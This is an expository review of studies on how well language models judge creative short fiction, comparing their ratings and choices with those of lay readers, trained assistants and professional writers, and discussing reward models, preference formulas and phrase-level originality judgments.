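Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, found a consistent preference large enough to reverse the averages. They asked 60 crowd workers and 60 language models to write creative stories of at most five sentences, each including one of four sets of three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump". They kept 431 stories after removing those that were much too short or too long.

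The two "experts" were psychology graduate students working as research assistants. They had experience of creative writing and training in the rating task, but were not professional writers, editors or writing teachers. Ismayilzada and colleagues cite research in which such "quasi-experts" rate as reliably as experts, but acknowledge that professional writers might have improved the study. Ninety-six lay readers also gave five ratings to each of 273 stories, and three model judges, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4, rated all 431.

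All the judges scored the stories without being told who wrote them, and guessed whether each story's author was a person or a machine.

| Judges | Creativity, human stories | Creativity, machine stories | Surprise, human stories | Surprise, machine stories | Authors guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained assistants | 3.58 | 2.33 | 3.20 | 1.68 | 94% |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | 2.21 | 2.96 | 81% |
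| Three models | 2.41 | 4.26 | 2.01 | 3.74 | 71% |

Both the lay readers and the models preferred the machine stories, the models by a wider margin. The assistants had the opposite preference. The group averages alone would produce a correlation of about −0.55 between the models' and the assistants' scores across the whole collection, even if their scores were unrelated within each group.

Self-preference can explain little of this gap, because only ten of the 60 writing models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the companies that made the judging models. The rest included very small open models, and the judges still gave the machine group an average of 4.26.

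The assistants' favourite stories suggest what they valued. In the human story they found most creative for the words "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", the narrator meets the actor Vin Diesel at the gym and asks whether he has any siblings named after petrol. In their favourite machine story, a robin has built a nest in the nozzle of a rusted fuel pump in an overgrown field. The human story makes a joke by giving the words new meanings, while the machine story keeps their usual meanings and adds description.

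Ismayilzada and colleagues tested which measurable features predicted each group's creativity ratings. The models and the lay readers gave higher ratings to stories with more different words, but this made no clear difference to the assistants' ratings. The best predictor of the assistants' ratings was how much a story's meaning differed from that of the other stories written for the same words. The models and the lay readers gave lower ratings to stories that differed more.

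This is weaker evidence about taste than it seems, because the machine stories resembled one another. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in them, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories. How much a story differs from the others therefore partly indicates whether a human or a machine wrote it, so a judge that favours either group for any reason will appear to reward or punish difference. Testing the features within each group would avoid this.

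The assistants' preference may also come partly from recognizing the author. They identified the author 94% of the time, so they could have marked stories down for sounding like a machine. Recognizing the author doesn't always have this effect, however, since the lay readers were right 81% of the time and still preferred the machine stories.

The three models agreed closely with one another, with reliabilities of 0.86 to 0.94, compared with 0.62 to 0.90 for the two assistants. But the models barely distinguished between creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness, and their scores for the four had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. The assistants' scores were also highly correlated, at 0.83 to 0.89. In both groups, the other three ratings add little to the rating for creativity.

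### When every story is human-written

When every story in a collection is human-written, a preference between human and machine writing can't affect the ratings, so they show only how raters rank the stories. Haim, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts*, used 997 human stories that psychologists had collected for an earlier study. Crowd workers had four minutes to write each story, in four to six sentences around three given words. Four people had rated every story for creativity. Haim and colleagues describe them only as human raters, so the results don't measure agreement with experts.

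They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 rate the stories four times each. Spearman's correlation with the human ratings was 0.39 for GPT-3.5 and 0.19 for Sonnet, which is about two years newer. Kendall's tau was 0.29 for GPT-3.5 and 0.15 for Sonnet. If there were no ties, these tau values would mean that GPT-3.5 ordered about 65 of every 100 pairs of stories the same way as the human raters, and Sonnet about 57.

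GPT-3.5's ratings correlated more closely with people's than did those of the newer model, Sonnet. Haim and colleagues had expected the opposite, and one passage of their discussion suggests that Sonnet may be closer to people. Length may explain some of the difference. The human raters were told not to focus on it, yet word count was the most useful feature for predicting their ratings. It also mattered for GPT-3.5's ratings of the same stories, and less for Sonnet's. GPT-3.5 may therefore have agreed better with people partly because both tended to rate longer stories higher.

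Ratings differed widely for one story about a couple with marital problems. They are about to leave on a cruise when the husband finds a gun and a silencer in his wife's luggage. She sheepishly admits that she was going to kill him, and he is delighted, because he was planning to kill her. All four people gave the story 5. GPT-3.5 gave it an average of 2, and Sonnet gave it 4.

The instructions may have contributed to such differences. The human raters first ranked ten stories and received suggestions about what to consider, including humour and how much a story "came alive". The models received short instructions and had to answer with a single number.

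Both models also rated stories they had written themselves, and scored them higher than the human ones. GPT-3.5 never gave its own stories less than 3. Self-preference often produces this pattern, but the models' stories may have been better, since crowd workers wrote the human ones in four minutes each. No people rated the machine stories, so the study can't show that the higher scores were undeserved.

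### Literature professors and very short fiction

In *Literary Language Mashup*, Aleman Manzanarez, Monroy and colleagues (2026) used raters with much stronger qualifications. Five academics with doctorates in literature and permanent university posts read six microfictions (very short stories) in Spanish. Two were by a writer with published books, two by a writer with work in anthologies and magazines, and two by a writer at the start of their career. Five models then answered the same questionnaire as the academics, GrAImes, which its designers based on how publishers assess submissions.

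Ten of the questionnaire's fifteen questions ask for a score from 1 to 5. They include whether the story allows more than a literal interpretation, whether it uses language in an original way, and whether the reader would give it as a present. The academics' scores averaged about 2.6, and the models' about 3.8.

Agreement between individual academics and models was close to zero. Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but also works for scores on a scale. They calculated alpha for each combination of academic, model and story. Of the 150 values, 103 were below zero and only two were above 0.3.

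The models' higher ratings explain part of this, because alpha, unlike a correlation, counts a difference in overall level as disagreement. Suppose an academic's ten answers and a model's ten answers each have a standard deviation of 1, and the model's average is 1.2 points higher. Alpha would be about 0.50 if the answers were perfectly correlated and about −0.20 if they were unrelated. Most of the published figures are much closer to −0.20, so higher ratings alone can't account for them.

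Each figure is also based on ten answers about a single story, so it shows whether the two judges saw the same strengths and weaknesses in that story, not whether they agreed about which stories are best. The academics' own scores varied considerably, which limits how closely any model could agree with them. The published confidence intervals aren't useful, because many don't contain the figure they accompany.

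The models' scores look closer to the academics' when averaged by story. Both groups gave their highest scores to the two pieces by the writer with published books, and the models' average was 4.3 for each. The academics scored the third and sixth pieces lowest. The models also ranked the third piece last, but the sixth tied for third place. This resembles the earlier pattern of better agreement on averages than on details, although six stories are too few to be sure.

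This questionnaire's overall average is also hard to interpret. The models gave the two best pieces 5.0 each for allowing several interpretations, but only 2.4 and 2.6 for being credible. Low credibility is not necessarily a fault in a fantastical story. A high score for reminding the reader of something they have read could be a compliment or a complaint about originality.

In a second experiment, sixteen literature enthusiasts from a YouTube channel and sixteen models rated six machine-written microfictions. The article's text reports model scores near the maximum of 5, but its tables show model averages between 2.1 and 3.1 for each question, close to the enthusiasts' overall average of about 2.5. Because of this discrepancy, the experiment cannot be used as evidence that models favour machine prose.

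A third experiment used the same 48 stories that Chakrabarty and colleagues had used in 2023, but with much newer models as judges. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a 2025 version of GPT-4o answered the GrAImes questions in English. All three gave the magazine stories their highest average scores, from 4.11 to 4.62 depending on the judge. GPT-4's stories came next, at 3.68 to 4.25, and those by GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3 came last.

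This is the clearest sign in these studies that newer models can prefer professional fiction to machine prose. The preference was weaker than that of the 2023 experts, who answered yes to about 85% of the questions for the magazine stories and 28% for GPT-4's. The models also ranked the sources slightly differently from the experts, who had put Claude 1.3 level with GPT-4 or just above it. The magazine stories appeared between 2020 and 2023, so the models' training data may have included them or discussion of them. Averages by source can't show whether the models preferred the same magazine stories as the experts.

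### Near-perfect scores for machine-written stories

Tutone and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether a model prefers prose by recent models, using stories longer than the five-sentence ones. They randomly sampled 100 human stories from the WritingPrompts forum. For the other 100 stories, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3 each wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words, using a separate set of prompts from the same forum.

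The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. It rated each of the eleven qualities in a separate conversation because, in early trials, its scores converged when it rated them all at once. The researchers ran the whole process three times.

Several of the eleven qualities overlap with those that matter most to critics. Authenticity means a genuine, personal voice. Originality means avoiding the clichés found in other texts on the topic, while novelty means a fresh central idea. Surprise covers twists and broken expectations. None of the eleven directly tests pacing or subtext.

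| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
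| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Readers saw little difference between the human and machine stories. They scored the machine stories significantly higher only for authenticity and elaboration, and with eleven comparisons the authenticity result could easily be chance. The judge scored the machine stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities. Its largest gap was 0.70 points, for novelty, but the top of the scale limited some of the other gaps. For creativity, the human stories already averaged 4.90 out of 5, so the machine stories could score at most 0.10 higher.

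Llama wrote none of the stories, so what Tutone and colleagues call a self-preference bias is a preference for machine prose in general. The models may share writing habits that a model judge rates highly. Haim and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 and Sonnet 3.7 used similar openings and even repeated characters' names across unrelated stories.

#### Surprise and elaboration

Among the human stories alone, the judge's ranking agreed best with the readers' on elaboration, with a Kendall's tau of 0.31. Tau was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Agreement on effectiveness, novelty and usefulness was also not statistically significant.

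The judge's scores for the human stories were more crowded at the top of the scale on elaboration (average 4.86) than on surprise (4.77), yet the elaboration scores still gave some information about readers' opinions. Crowding therefore doesn't explain the failure on surprise. Elaboration is easier to judge because a model can recognise detail and description without following the plot. To judge surprise, it has to estimate what a reader would expect at each point and how far the story departs from that.

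The readers' and the judge's creativity scores also seem to have reflected different qualities. Readers' scores were most closely related to novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity, while the judge's were most closely related to elaboration and had no correlation with surprise. This fits Ismayilzada and colleagues' finding that other judges' ratings rose with the number of different words in a story. Automatic measures such as perplexity did not predict the readers' judgments any better.

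#### Limits of the comparison

Most of the readers were not experts. Tutone and colleagues recruited 115 people through a website, including students, members of the public, and some professors and researchers. Nearly two-thirds had a university degree, but only three had a doctorate, and the published comparison doesn't separate those who knew about literature from everyone else. The study is good evidence that the judge differed from a general audience, but it can't show whether professional writers would have agreed with the readers or, like the two assistants in the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues, preferred the human stories.

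The readers gave 441 ratings, or about 2.2 per story. That is enough to compare averages over 100 stories, but too few to rank individual stories well. If a single reader's scores had a reliability of 0.3, an assumed but plausible value for lay readers, averages of 2.2 ratings would have a reliability of about 0.49. Any judge's correlation with those averages would then be at most about 0.70, or a tau of roughly 0.5. The 0.31 for elaboration would be respectable against that limit. The 0.01 for surprise would still be close to zero, although with 100 stories the margin of error is at least 0.13 in either direction.

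Translation is a more serious problem for questions of voice. Readers could choose English or Italian, and 91% were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories, and each model translated its own, so anyone who read a human story in Italian was reading a machine's sentences. This may have smoothed out the quirks that make a writer's voice recognisable, and so helped to make the two groups of stories look alike. The readers' slight preference for the machine stories on authenticity is weak evidence about voice for the same reason.

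The judge and the readers also had different instructions. For readers, 1 meant poor and 5 meant excellent. The judge's instructions defined 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect", so a competent but ordinary story could deserve a 5 for elaboration just for having plenty of detail. This may have raised all of the judge's scores, but it doesn't explain why the machine stories gained more, since the judge used the same wording for both groups of stories.

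The usefulness results have a separate problem. Tutone and colleagues defined usefulness as how well a story answers its prompt, but the judge received only the story, not the prompt.

Finally, the results come from one judge, Llama 3.3, which dates from 2024, before any of the models whose stories it rated. Tutone and colleagues chose it because it is open and others can repeat the experiment, and they accept that newer commercial models may be biased to a different degree. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 preferred magazine fiction in another experiment, which is a reason to expect some variation. But the machine stories in that experiment were by models from 2023, so it doesn't show how the same judges would treat the more polished prose of GPT-5.2.

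#### What a ceiling hides

Ceiling effects remove the main advantage that model judges had in the early studies, which was their ability to rank systems. Averaging many scores reduces random error only if the scores differ. Llama gave all five writing models only fives on six qualities, so the models tied on those qualities. A larger sample of similar stories would probably have produced more fives.

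Not every judge shows this ceiling effect. The three judges used by Ismayilzada and colleagues gave human stories an average of 2.41 for creativity, so they did use the lower half of the scale. Compared with the assistants' scores, however, theirs were still strongly biased towards machine prose. A wider spread of scores would let a judge like Llama rank the five models, but it could still rank them higher for prose habits that trained readers dislike.

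## Choosing the better of two passages

A judge can choose the better of two passages instead of scoring each one. Models trained on one group's choices can predict them fairly well. The best models agree with a Reddit forum's votes on 78% of pairs and with professional writers' rankings on about 73%. Their accuracy often doesn't carry over to other readers and other kinds of text. Trained writers switched to preferring machine prose when it improved, so a judge that prefers machine prose is not always wrong.

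### How a reward model learns from choices

A forced choice rules out the ties that cause ceiling effects. Researchers usually report accuracy, the percentage of pairs on which the judge picks the text that the human readers preferred. If the judge gets each pair in both orders, always picking the first text scores 50%, the same as guessing. An accuracy of 75% is halfway from chance to perfect, which is a kappa of 0.50. A judge that scores 10% can tell the two texts apart but usually picks the one the readers rejected.

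Disagreement between experts limits accuracy, as it limits correlation. Suppose two experts agree on 70% of pairs, and each has the same chance of picking the text most experts prefer in every pair. That chance must be about 82%, because 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.70. A judge that always picked the text most experts prefer would match a single expert about 82% of the time, and no judge could do better.

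Many reward models learn from choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. The model gives each text a score, r, and the gap between two scores determines how likely readers are to prefer text A to text B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the probability that readers choose A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Training adjusts the model to make the readers' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the readers' choice. Here it is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The penalty is larger when the model is confident and wrong. If it had put A ahead by 3 points and the readers chose B, the penalty would be 3.05.

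This formula uses only the difference between two stories' scores. Adding ten points to every story's score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so neither the scores nor the choices they are based on can show whether a story is good.

### Predicting a forum's votes

Fein and colleagues built LitBench from votes on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, not from expert judgments. Besides the 2,480 test pairs, it has 43,827 pairs of stories for training, all posted before 2023.

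Votes depend on more than quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. A story posted early has longer to collect votes, so they kept a pair only if the winner was posted later than the loser. They also required a clear gap in votes. The longer story still won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until it won no more often than the shorter one. These filters affected test results. A small model trained without the timing rule scored only about 65%, and one trained without the length rule scored about 70% and mostly picked the longer story.

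The best untrained judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of the test pairs (kappa 0.46). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 70%, and three small open models reached between 58% and 66%. Two kinds of trained model reached 78% (kappa 0.56), one using the Bradley-Terry formula and the other naming the better story. Training a model to write out its reasons first lowered its accuracy to 72%.

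The trained models had an advantage because they had seen what this forum likes. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline. A statistical analysis of the pairs linked winning to introspection and witty dialogue, and losing to long passages of world-building. Literary editors may share some of these preferences, but LitBench can't show whether they do. In three of the prompts they tried, the researchers asked untrained judges to predict which story would get more votes on Reddit, which is a different task from judging which is better.

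The reward model's rankings were much less reliable on new stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used the reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the story it ranked best only 56.4% of the time, although the best and worst of 64 stories should be relatively easy to tell apart. The crowd workers may have disagreed among themselves, but the result is weak support for using the reward model to train other models to write stories.

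### Learning from professional writers

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model on professional writers' edits of machine prose. Each of the 1,000 training examples pairs a machine-written paragraph with a writer's edited version and includes a quality score for each. The model learns to rank the edited version higher and to predict the scores.

They tested it on the five collections of pairs that make up their writing-quality benchmark. Only two of the five record choices by experts. In another two, the researchers assumed that the published author's text was better, and no reader compared the texts. The table shows accuracy in percent. The detector is Pangram, a commercial tool designed to estimate whether a text is machine-written, not to judge its quality. The last column comes from Fein and colleagues, who tested their LitBench model on the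 same benchmark.

| Texts compared | Who chose | GPT-4o | o3 | Detector | Trained on edits | Trained on LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine paragraphs and edited versions | Professional writers | 38 | 41 | 57 | 73 | 48 |
| Stories from the 2023 TTCW study | Experts | 56 | 85 | 73 | 81 | 47 |
| Magazine fiction and machine imitations | Nobody | 8 | 68 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Authors' passages and students' imitations | Nobody | 48 | 68 | 47 | 67 | 67 |
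| Answers by chatbots | Crowd | 55 | 60 | 48 | 51 | 54 |
| Average | | 41 | 64 | 65 | 74 | 53 |

The trained model's clearest advantage is on the edited paragraphs. Three writers ranked the versions of each paragraph, and the model picked the version they preferred 73% of the time. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model, o3, both scored below 50%, so they tended to prefer the versions the writers liked less. But this test uses the same kind of text as the trained model's training examples.

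The TTCW stories are a better test of whether the skill transfers, because they are complete and different experts judged them. The trained model reached 81%, but o3 reached 85% without any special training. Much of this success could come from recognising whether a human or a machine wrote each story. Half of the pairs include a story from *The New Yorker*, which the experts nearly always preferred, and the detector reached 73% by telling human from machine writing. If the trained model and o3 got all of these mixed pairs right, they ordered about 61% and 71% of the machine-written pairs correctly. There are only 36 machine-written pairs, so a model could reach either figure just by recognising GPT-3.5's weak stories.

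o3 did far better than GPT-4o on these stories, which suggests that newer models have come closer to the experts' preference for magazine fiction. Its 41% on the edited paragraphs suggests that it still didn't value the changes professional writers make to a machine's draft.

GPT-4o scored 8% on the magazine fiction, so it preferred the machine imitation more than nine times out of ten. GPT-4o wrote half of the imitations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest. Even if GPT-4o always chose its own imitations, it must also have chosen at least 85% of Claude's, so preference for its own writing can't fully explain the result.

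Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu give an example in which a model picks its own paragraph over one by Annie Ernaux. Ernaux describes dinner in a mirrored restaurant in Tours, and her father's resentment at being treated with contempt because they were not smart customers. In the model's version, the narrator explains that this was the moment "when social class became visible to me". The model credited its own version with more emotional depth and, under pacing, a smoother flow. It rewarded explicitly stating a meaning that Ernaux leaves largely to the scene, and treated easy reading as good pacing.

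Giving GPT-4o five examples of correct choices raised its average from 41% to 54%, but further examples did not help. The model trained on edits did no better than guessing on the crowd's choices between chatbot answers, and the LitBench model did no better than guessing on either collection with expert choices. Neither model's training transferred to the other's readers, but the texts also differed, so the change of readers may not fully explain the failure. The two models did equally well at choosing between authors' passages and students' imitations, the only collection in which people wrote both texts.

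The strongest check on the edit-trained reward model compared its scores with new rankings by nine professional writers. GPT-4o and a Llama model drafted fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and versions of each model trained on the edits then revised the drafts. The reward model scored 20 revisions of each draft. Three writers ranked the draft, a randomly chosen revision and the highest-scoring revision. The writers agreed with the reward model's ordering of two texts 66% of the time. Agreement was 55% when the two scores differed by less than half a point and 80% when they differed by more than three points. The size of the gap therefore helps predict whether a writer will agree, at least for revisions of machine prose.

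### Pairs matched for correctness

A judge can do well on many preference tests by noticing mistakes, such as bad grammar or an ignored instruction. Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Beyond Correctness*. Their WritingPreferenceBench has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, covering fiction, poetry, advertising and other genres. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed those with obvious errors.

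The human standard came from 11 annotators hired through a professional service. They passed a test in critiquing creative texts and had eight hours of training, but the selection criteria did not require them to be writers or editors. They scored each text from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative enough to publish, instead of choosing between texts directly. The researchers then formed pairs in which at least two of three annotators favoured the same text.

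Fourteen untrained models averaged 53.9% across all genres, and four standard reward models, which output a score directly, averaged 52.7%. Ying and colleagues describe both results as no better than chance. That is true of the averages, but not of every judge. The best untrained model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, reached 68.7% on the English pairs, far outside the margin of error for 1,200 pairs. Results for fiction alone also vary widely:

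| Judges | English fiction, average % (range) | Chinese fiction, average % (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 untrained models | 53 (41–71) | 66 (51–80) |
| 4 standard reward models | 45 (34–63) | 54 (52–56) |
| 3 reward models that reason before choosing | 69 (57–90) | 72 (57–86) |

The Chinese pairs may have been easier to judge, since the median scores of the preferred and rejected texts were 3 and 1 in Chinese but 3 and 2 in English. The English figures for the standard reward models are also doubtful, because two models have identical results in every genre, which looks like a copying error.

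Ying and colleagues conclude that a model may need to reason before it chooses in order to judge creative quality. They rely on one reward model's English average of 81.8%, but the other two that reason first scored 57% and 63%. Reasoning gave the untrained models no consistent advantage either, and o3 scored only 48%. On LitBench, writing out reasons made the trained judges worse. The evidence for reasoning therefore comes mainly from one model, whose success may have other causes.

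None of the reward models had trained on these pairs, and their scores show that preferences learned elsewhere mostly transferred badly to creative writing. It is less certain that judges are wildly unstable from one genre to another. One model's accuracy ranged from 18% on Chinese poetry to 62% on role-playing, but the percentages imply that the poetry category has only about 11 pairs, so 18% is two correct answers. The English scriptwriting results are more informative, even with about 23 pairs, because 13 of the 14 untrained models scored below 50% and so appear to share a preference that the annotators did not.

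The pairs may not be as well matched as intended. The preferred English texts varied in length three times as much as the rejected ones, so length may still have influenced some judges.

### Imitating an author's voice

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked readers to compare human and machine passages for quality and for fidelity to a particular author's style and voice. For the second comparison, readers saw an original passage and chose which of two imitations was closer to it. A writer with a distinctive voice of their own could do badly on the second comparison.

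Twenty-eight writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a master's degree in fine arts (MFA), imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Junot Díaz and Margaret Atwood. For each passage of up to 450 words, the writers received 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt. This produced 150 pairs of human and machine passages.

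For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on the author's complete works except the passage to be imitated. They paired each of the 30 resulting passages with three human ones, for another 90 pairs. Three of the MFA-trained writers judged each pair without knowing the source, and never judged their own work. About 20 college-educated general readers also judged each pair.

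The table shows how often readers chose the machine passage. The figures for prompted models are calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Closer in voice, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Better written, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Closer in voice, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |

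The odds ratios look more dramatic. For the MFA-trained readers' choices on voice after fine-tuning, the ratio is 8.16. This is the odds of choosing the machine passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one, which in a forced choice equals the square of the ordinary odds. A 74% preference gives odds of 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.8, whose square is about 8. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports that experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the machine passage in 62% afterwards. These figures are higher than the table implies, possibly because they count the majority verdict on each pair.

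Experts agreed more about quality after fine-tuning improved the machine prose, with kappa rising from 0.41 to 0.67, so the reversal was not the result of random choices. With choices split 58 to 42, a kappa of 0.67 means that two experts picked the same passage in about 84% of pairs. Their kappa for voice was 0.58 before fine-tuning and 0.54 afterwards. General readers barely agreed with one another on quality, with kappas of 0.08 and 0.12.

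Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that the experts disliked. Pangram, an AI-text detector, identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more machine-like a prompted passage looked to Pangram, the worse it did with the MFA-trained readers, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. The readers complained that Gemini's prompted imitation of Díaz was oddly poetic and full of purple prose. The fine-tuned version used Spanish slang and crude humour much as Díaz does, and they preferred it to the human imitation.

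The correlation between the experts' judgments of quality and voice also fell after fine-tuning, from 0.64 to 0.39. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon suggest that signs of machine writing had lowered both judgments, and that readers could judge quality and voice separately once those signs disappeared.

The experiment doesn't show that machines write better fiction than trained writers. The prompts supplied the events, so neither side had to invent a story, and readers can tell little about a whole story's pacing from a 450-word passage. The human writers were imitating others rather than writing in their own voices. The researchers also had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies in the fine-tuned passages before anyone judged them.

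### When the machine passage is the right choice

Some tests count any preference for machine text as an error, which makes a judge's accuracy depend on how good the machine text is. A judge that recognised human writing perfectly and always chose it would agree with an individual MFA-trained reader on quality about 73% of the time for the prompted passages, but only 42% for the fine-tuned ones. It could reach either figure without understanding what made a passage good.

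The same assumption can enter a reward model's training. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu retrained theirs with 100 paragraphs by prize-winning authors, all labelled 10 out of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, all labelled 7.5. The retrained reward model gave prize-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and gave language models writing from short prompts medians of 4.8 to 6.6. This ranking may be right, but it is partly built into the labels, so it is weak independent evidence that the language models write worse.

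GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred prompted models' imitations of magazine fiction, which still looks like an error by expert standards. MFA-trained readers usually preferred even other students' imitations to prompted machine prose. But experts did not judge the same pairs as GPT-4o, so the size of the error is unknown.

Readers' reasons also suggest where model judges may go wrong. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay readers mostly praised passages for being clear, well organised and easy to follow. Experts wrote more about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and how imagery and sentence structure served the meaning. When the model preferred its own paragraph to Ernaux's, it cited clarity and flow, much as the lay readers did. This is only one example, but it fits the results for the prompted passages, where lay readers liked machine prose that experts rejected.

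The main results of the MFA experiment don't include choices by model judges. The closest test is in the writing-quality benchmark, which compares the MFA-trained writers' imitations with the original authors' passages rather than with machine prose. Chakrabarty and Dhillon have released the readers' choices and reasons, so researchers could give current models the same pairs. The models' agreement with readers on the quality of the fine-tuned passages could then be compared with the 84% agreement between two MFA-trained readers.

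## Professional writers reading line by line

A reader's choice between two passages doesn't show which words influenced it. Two studies had professional writers mark individual phrases, one for originality and the other for faults, and then tested whether models marked the same ones. Models did much better than chance at finding phrases the writers thought original. They did worse with phrases that didn't fit their context, but the writers may not have agreed much about those.

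### Three questions about each expression

For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) hired 26 professional writers to read fiction closely. Some came from the mailing lists of leading MFA programmes, and others were published writers with master's degrees in English writing or literature.

The main study used 100 passages of about 400 words, half of them from fiction in *The New Yorker*. Two open models, OLMo and the newer, larger OLMo-2, each wrote 25 passages from one-sentence summaries of the magazine passages. Saakyan and colleagues chose these models because their training text is public, which let them check that it didn't include the magazine passages. In a small follow-up, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote five passages each. Three writers read each passage in the main study, and four did in the follow-up.

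A program split the passages at punctuation marks and highlighted about half of the resulting expressions. The writers answered three yes-or-no questions about each one:

- Does it make sense on its own?
- Does it make sense in context and flow naturally?
- Is it novel, meaning unusual, surprising or original in this text?

An expression counted as creative only if a writer answered yes to all three questions. Writers had to explain every judgment of novelty and could also mark creative expressions that the program had not highlighted. They made 8,618 judgments of 2,783 highlighted expressions.

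### Why rare wording is not enough

Researchers often estimate originality by checking how rare a text's wording is in a very large collection of writing. Such measures have given conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) cites one study in which professional authors scored 66% higher than models, and another, using a similar measure, in which models scored above the human average after further training.

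Saakyan and colleagues measured rarity against the text used to train the OLMo models. To score a word, their program finds the longest run of words just before it that also appears in the training text, then checks how often the word comes next. If the run appears 200 times and the word follows it four times, the word's probability is 0.02. An expression's perplexity combines the probabilities of its words and is higher for rarer wording. For two words with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, it is 1 / √(0.5 × 0.02), or 10.

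Writers were more likely to judge an expression creative if its wording was rare, as measured by perplexity. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of perplexity nearly doubled the odds (an odds ratio of 1.96). Even so, only about 9% of judgments in the rarest quarter of expressions were "creative". The statistical model implies a rate of about 4% for a magazine expression of average rarity, so choosing the rarest quarter roughly doubles the rate. But this misses many creative expressions, since about a quarter of them had below-average perplexity.

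One of these is "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a magazine passage. Its words and word order are ordinary, but a writer judged it creative because it shows the narrator's emotional distance and how that distance causes the problems with his partner.

At the other extreme, GPT-5 wrote that a character "said the morning blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The wording is very rare, but the expression failed the test of fitting its context. The strangeness of the image can't be the whole reason, because the instructions for the writers gave a similar image, of tables that seem to grow heavier when a woman walks in, as an example of novelty. Presumably the surrounding passage also has to make sense of the image.

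The writers found fault with the magazine too. One described a fragment about a child who was "at once a present fundamental fact" as a misadventure in word choice, punctuation and structure. In general, though, the magazine's contributors could use rare wording and still make sense, while the open models often couldn't. Each standard deviation of extra rarity reduced the odds of an expression fitting its context by about 38% for OLMo-2 and 16% for OLMo, but made no difference for the magazine. The follow-up showed a similar tendency for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but five passages from each were too few to confirm it.

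Other researchers have found that unexpected wording is an unreliable guide to originality. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) reports only moderate correlations between how improbable a metaphor is according to a model and how novel people think it is. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), both methods of making a model's stories less predictable also produced incoherent ones.

### How far the writers agreed

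Saakyan and colleagues report free-marginal kappas of 0.78 for novelty and 0.72 for fit. These look high for judgments of this kind, but free-marginal kappa always sets chance agreement on a yes-or-no question at 50%. The researchers chose it because ordinary kappa can look misleadingly low when one answer is rare, and here only 7% of judgments were "novel" and 8% were "ill-fitting".

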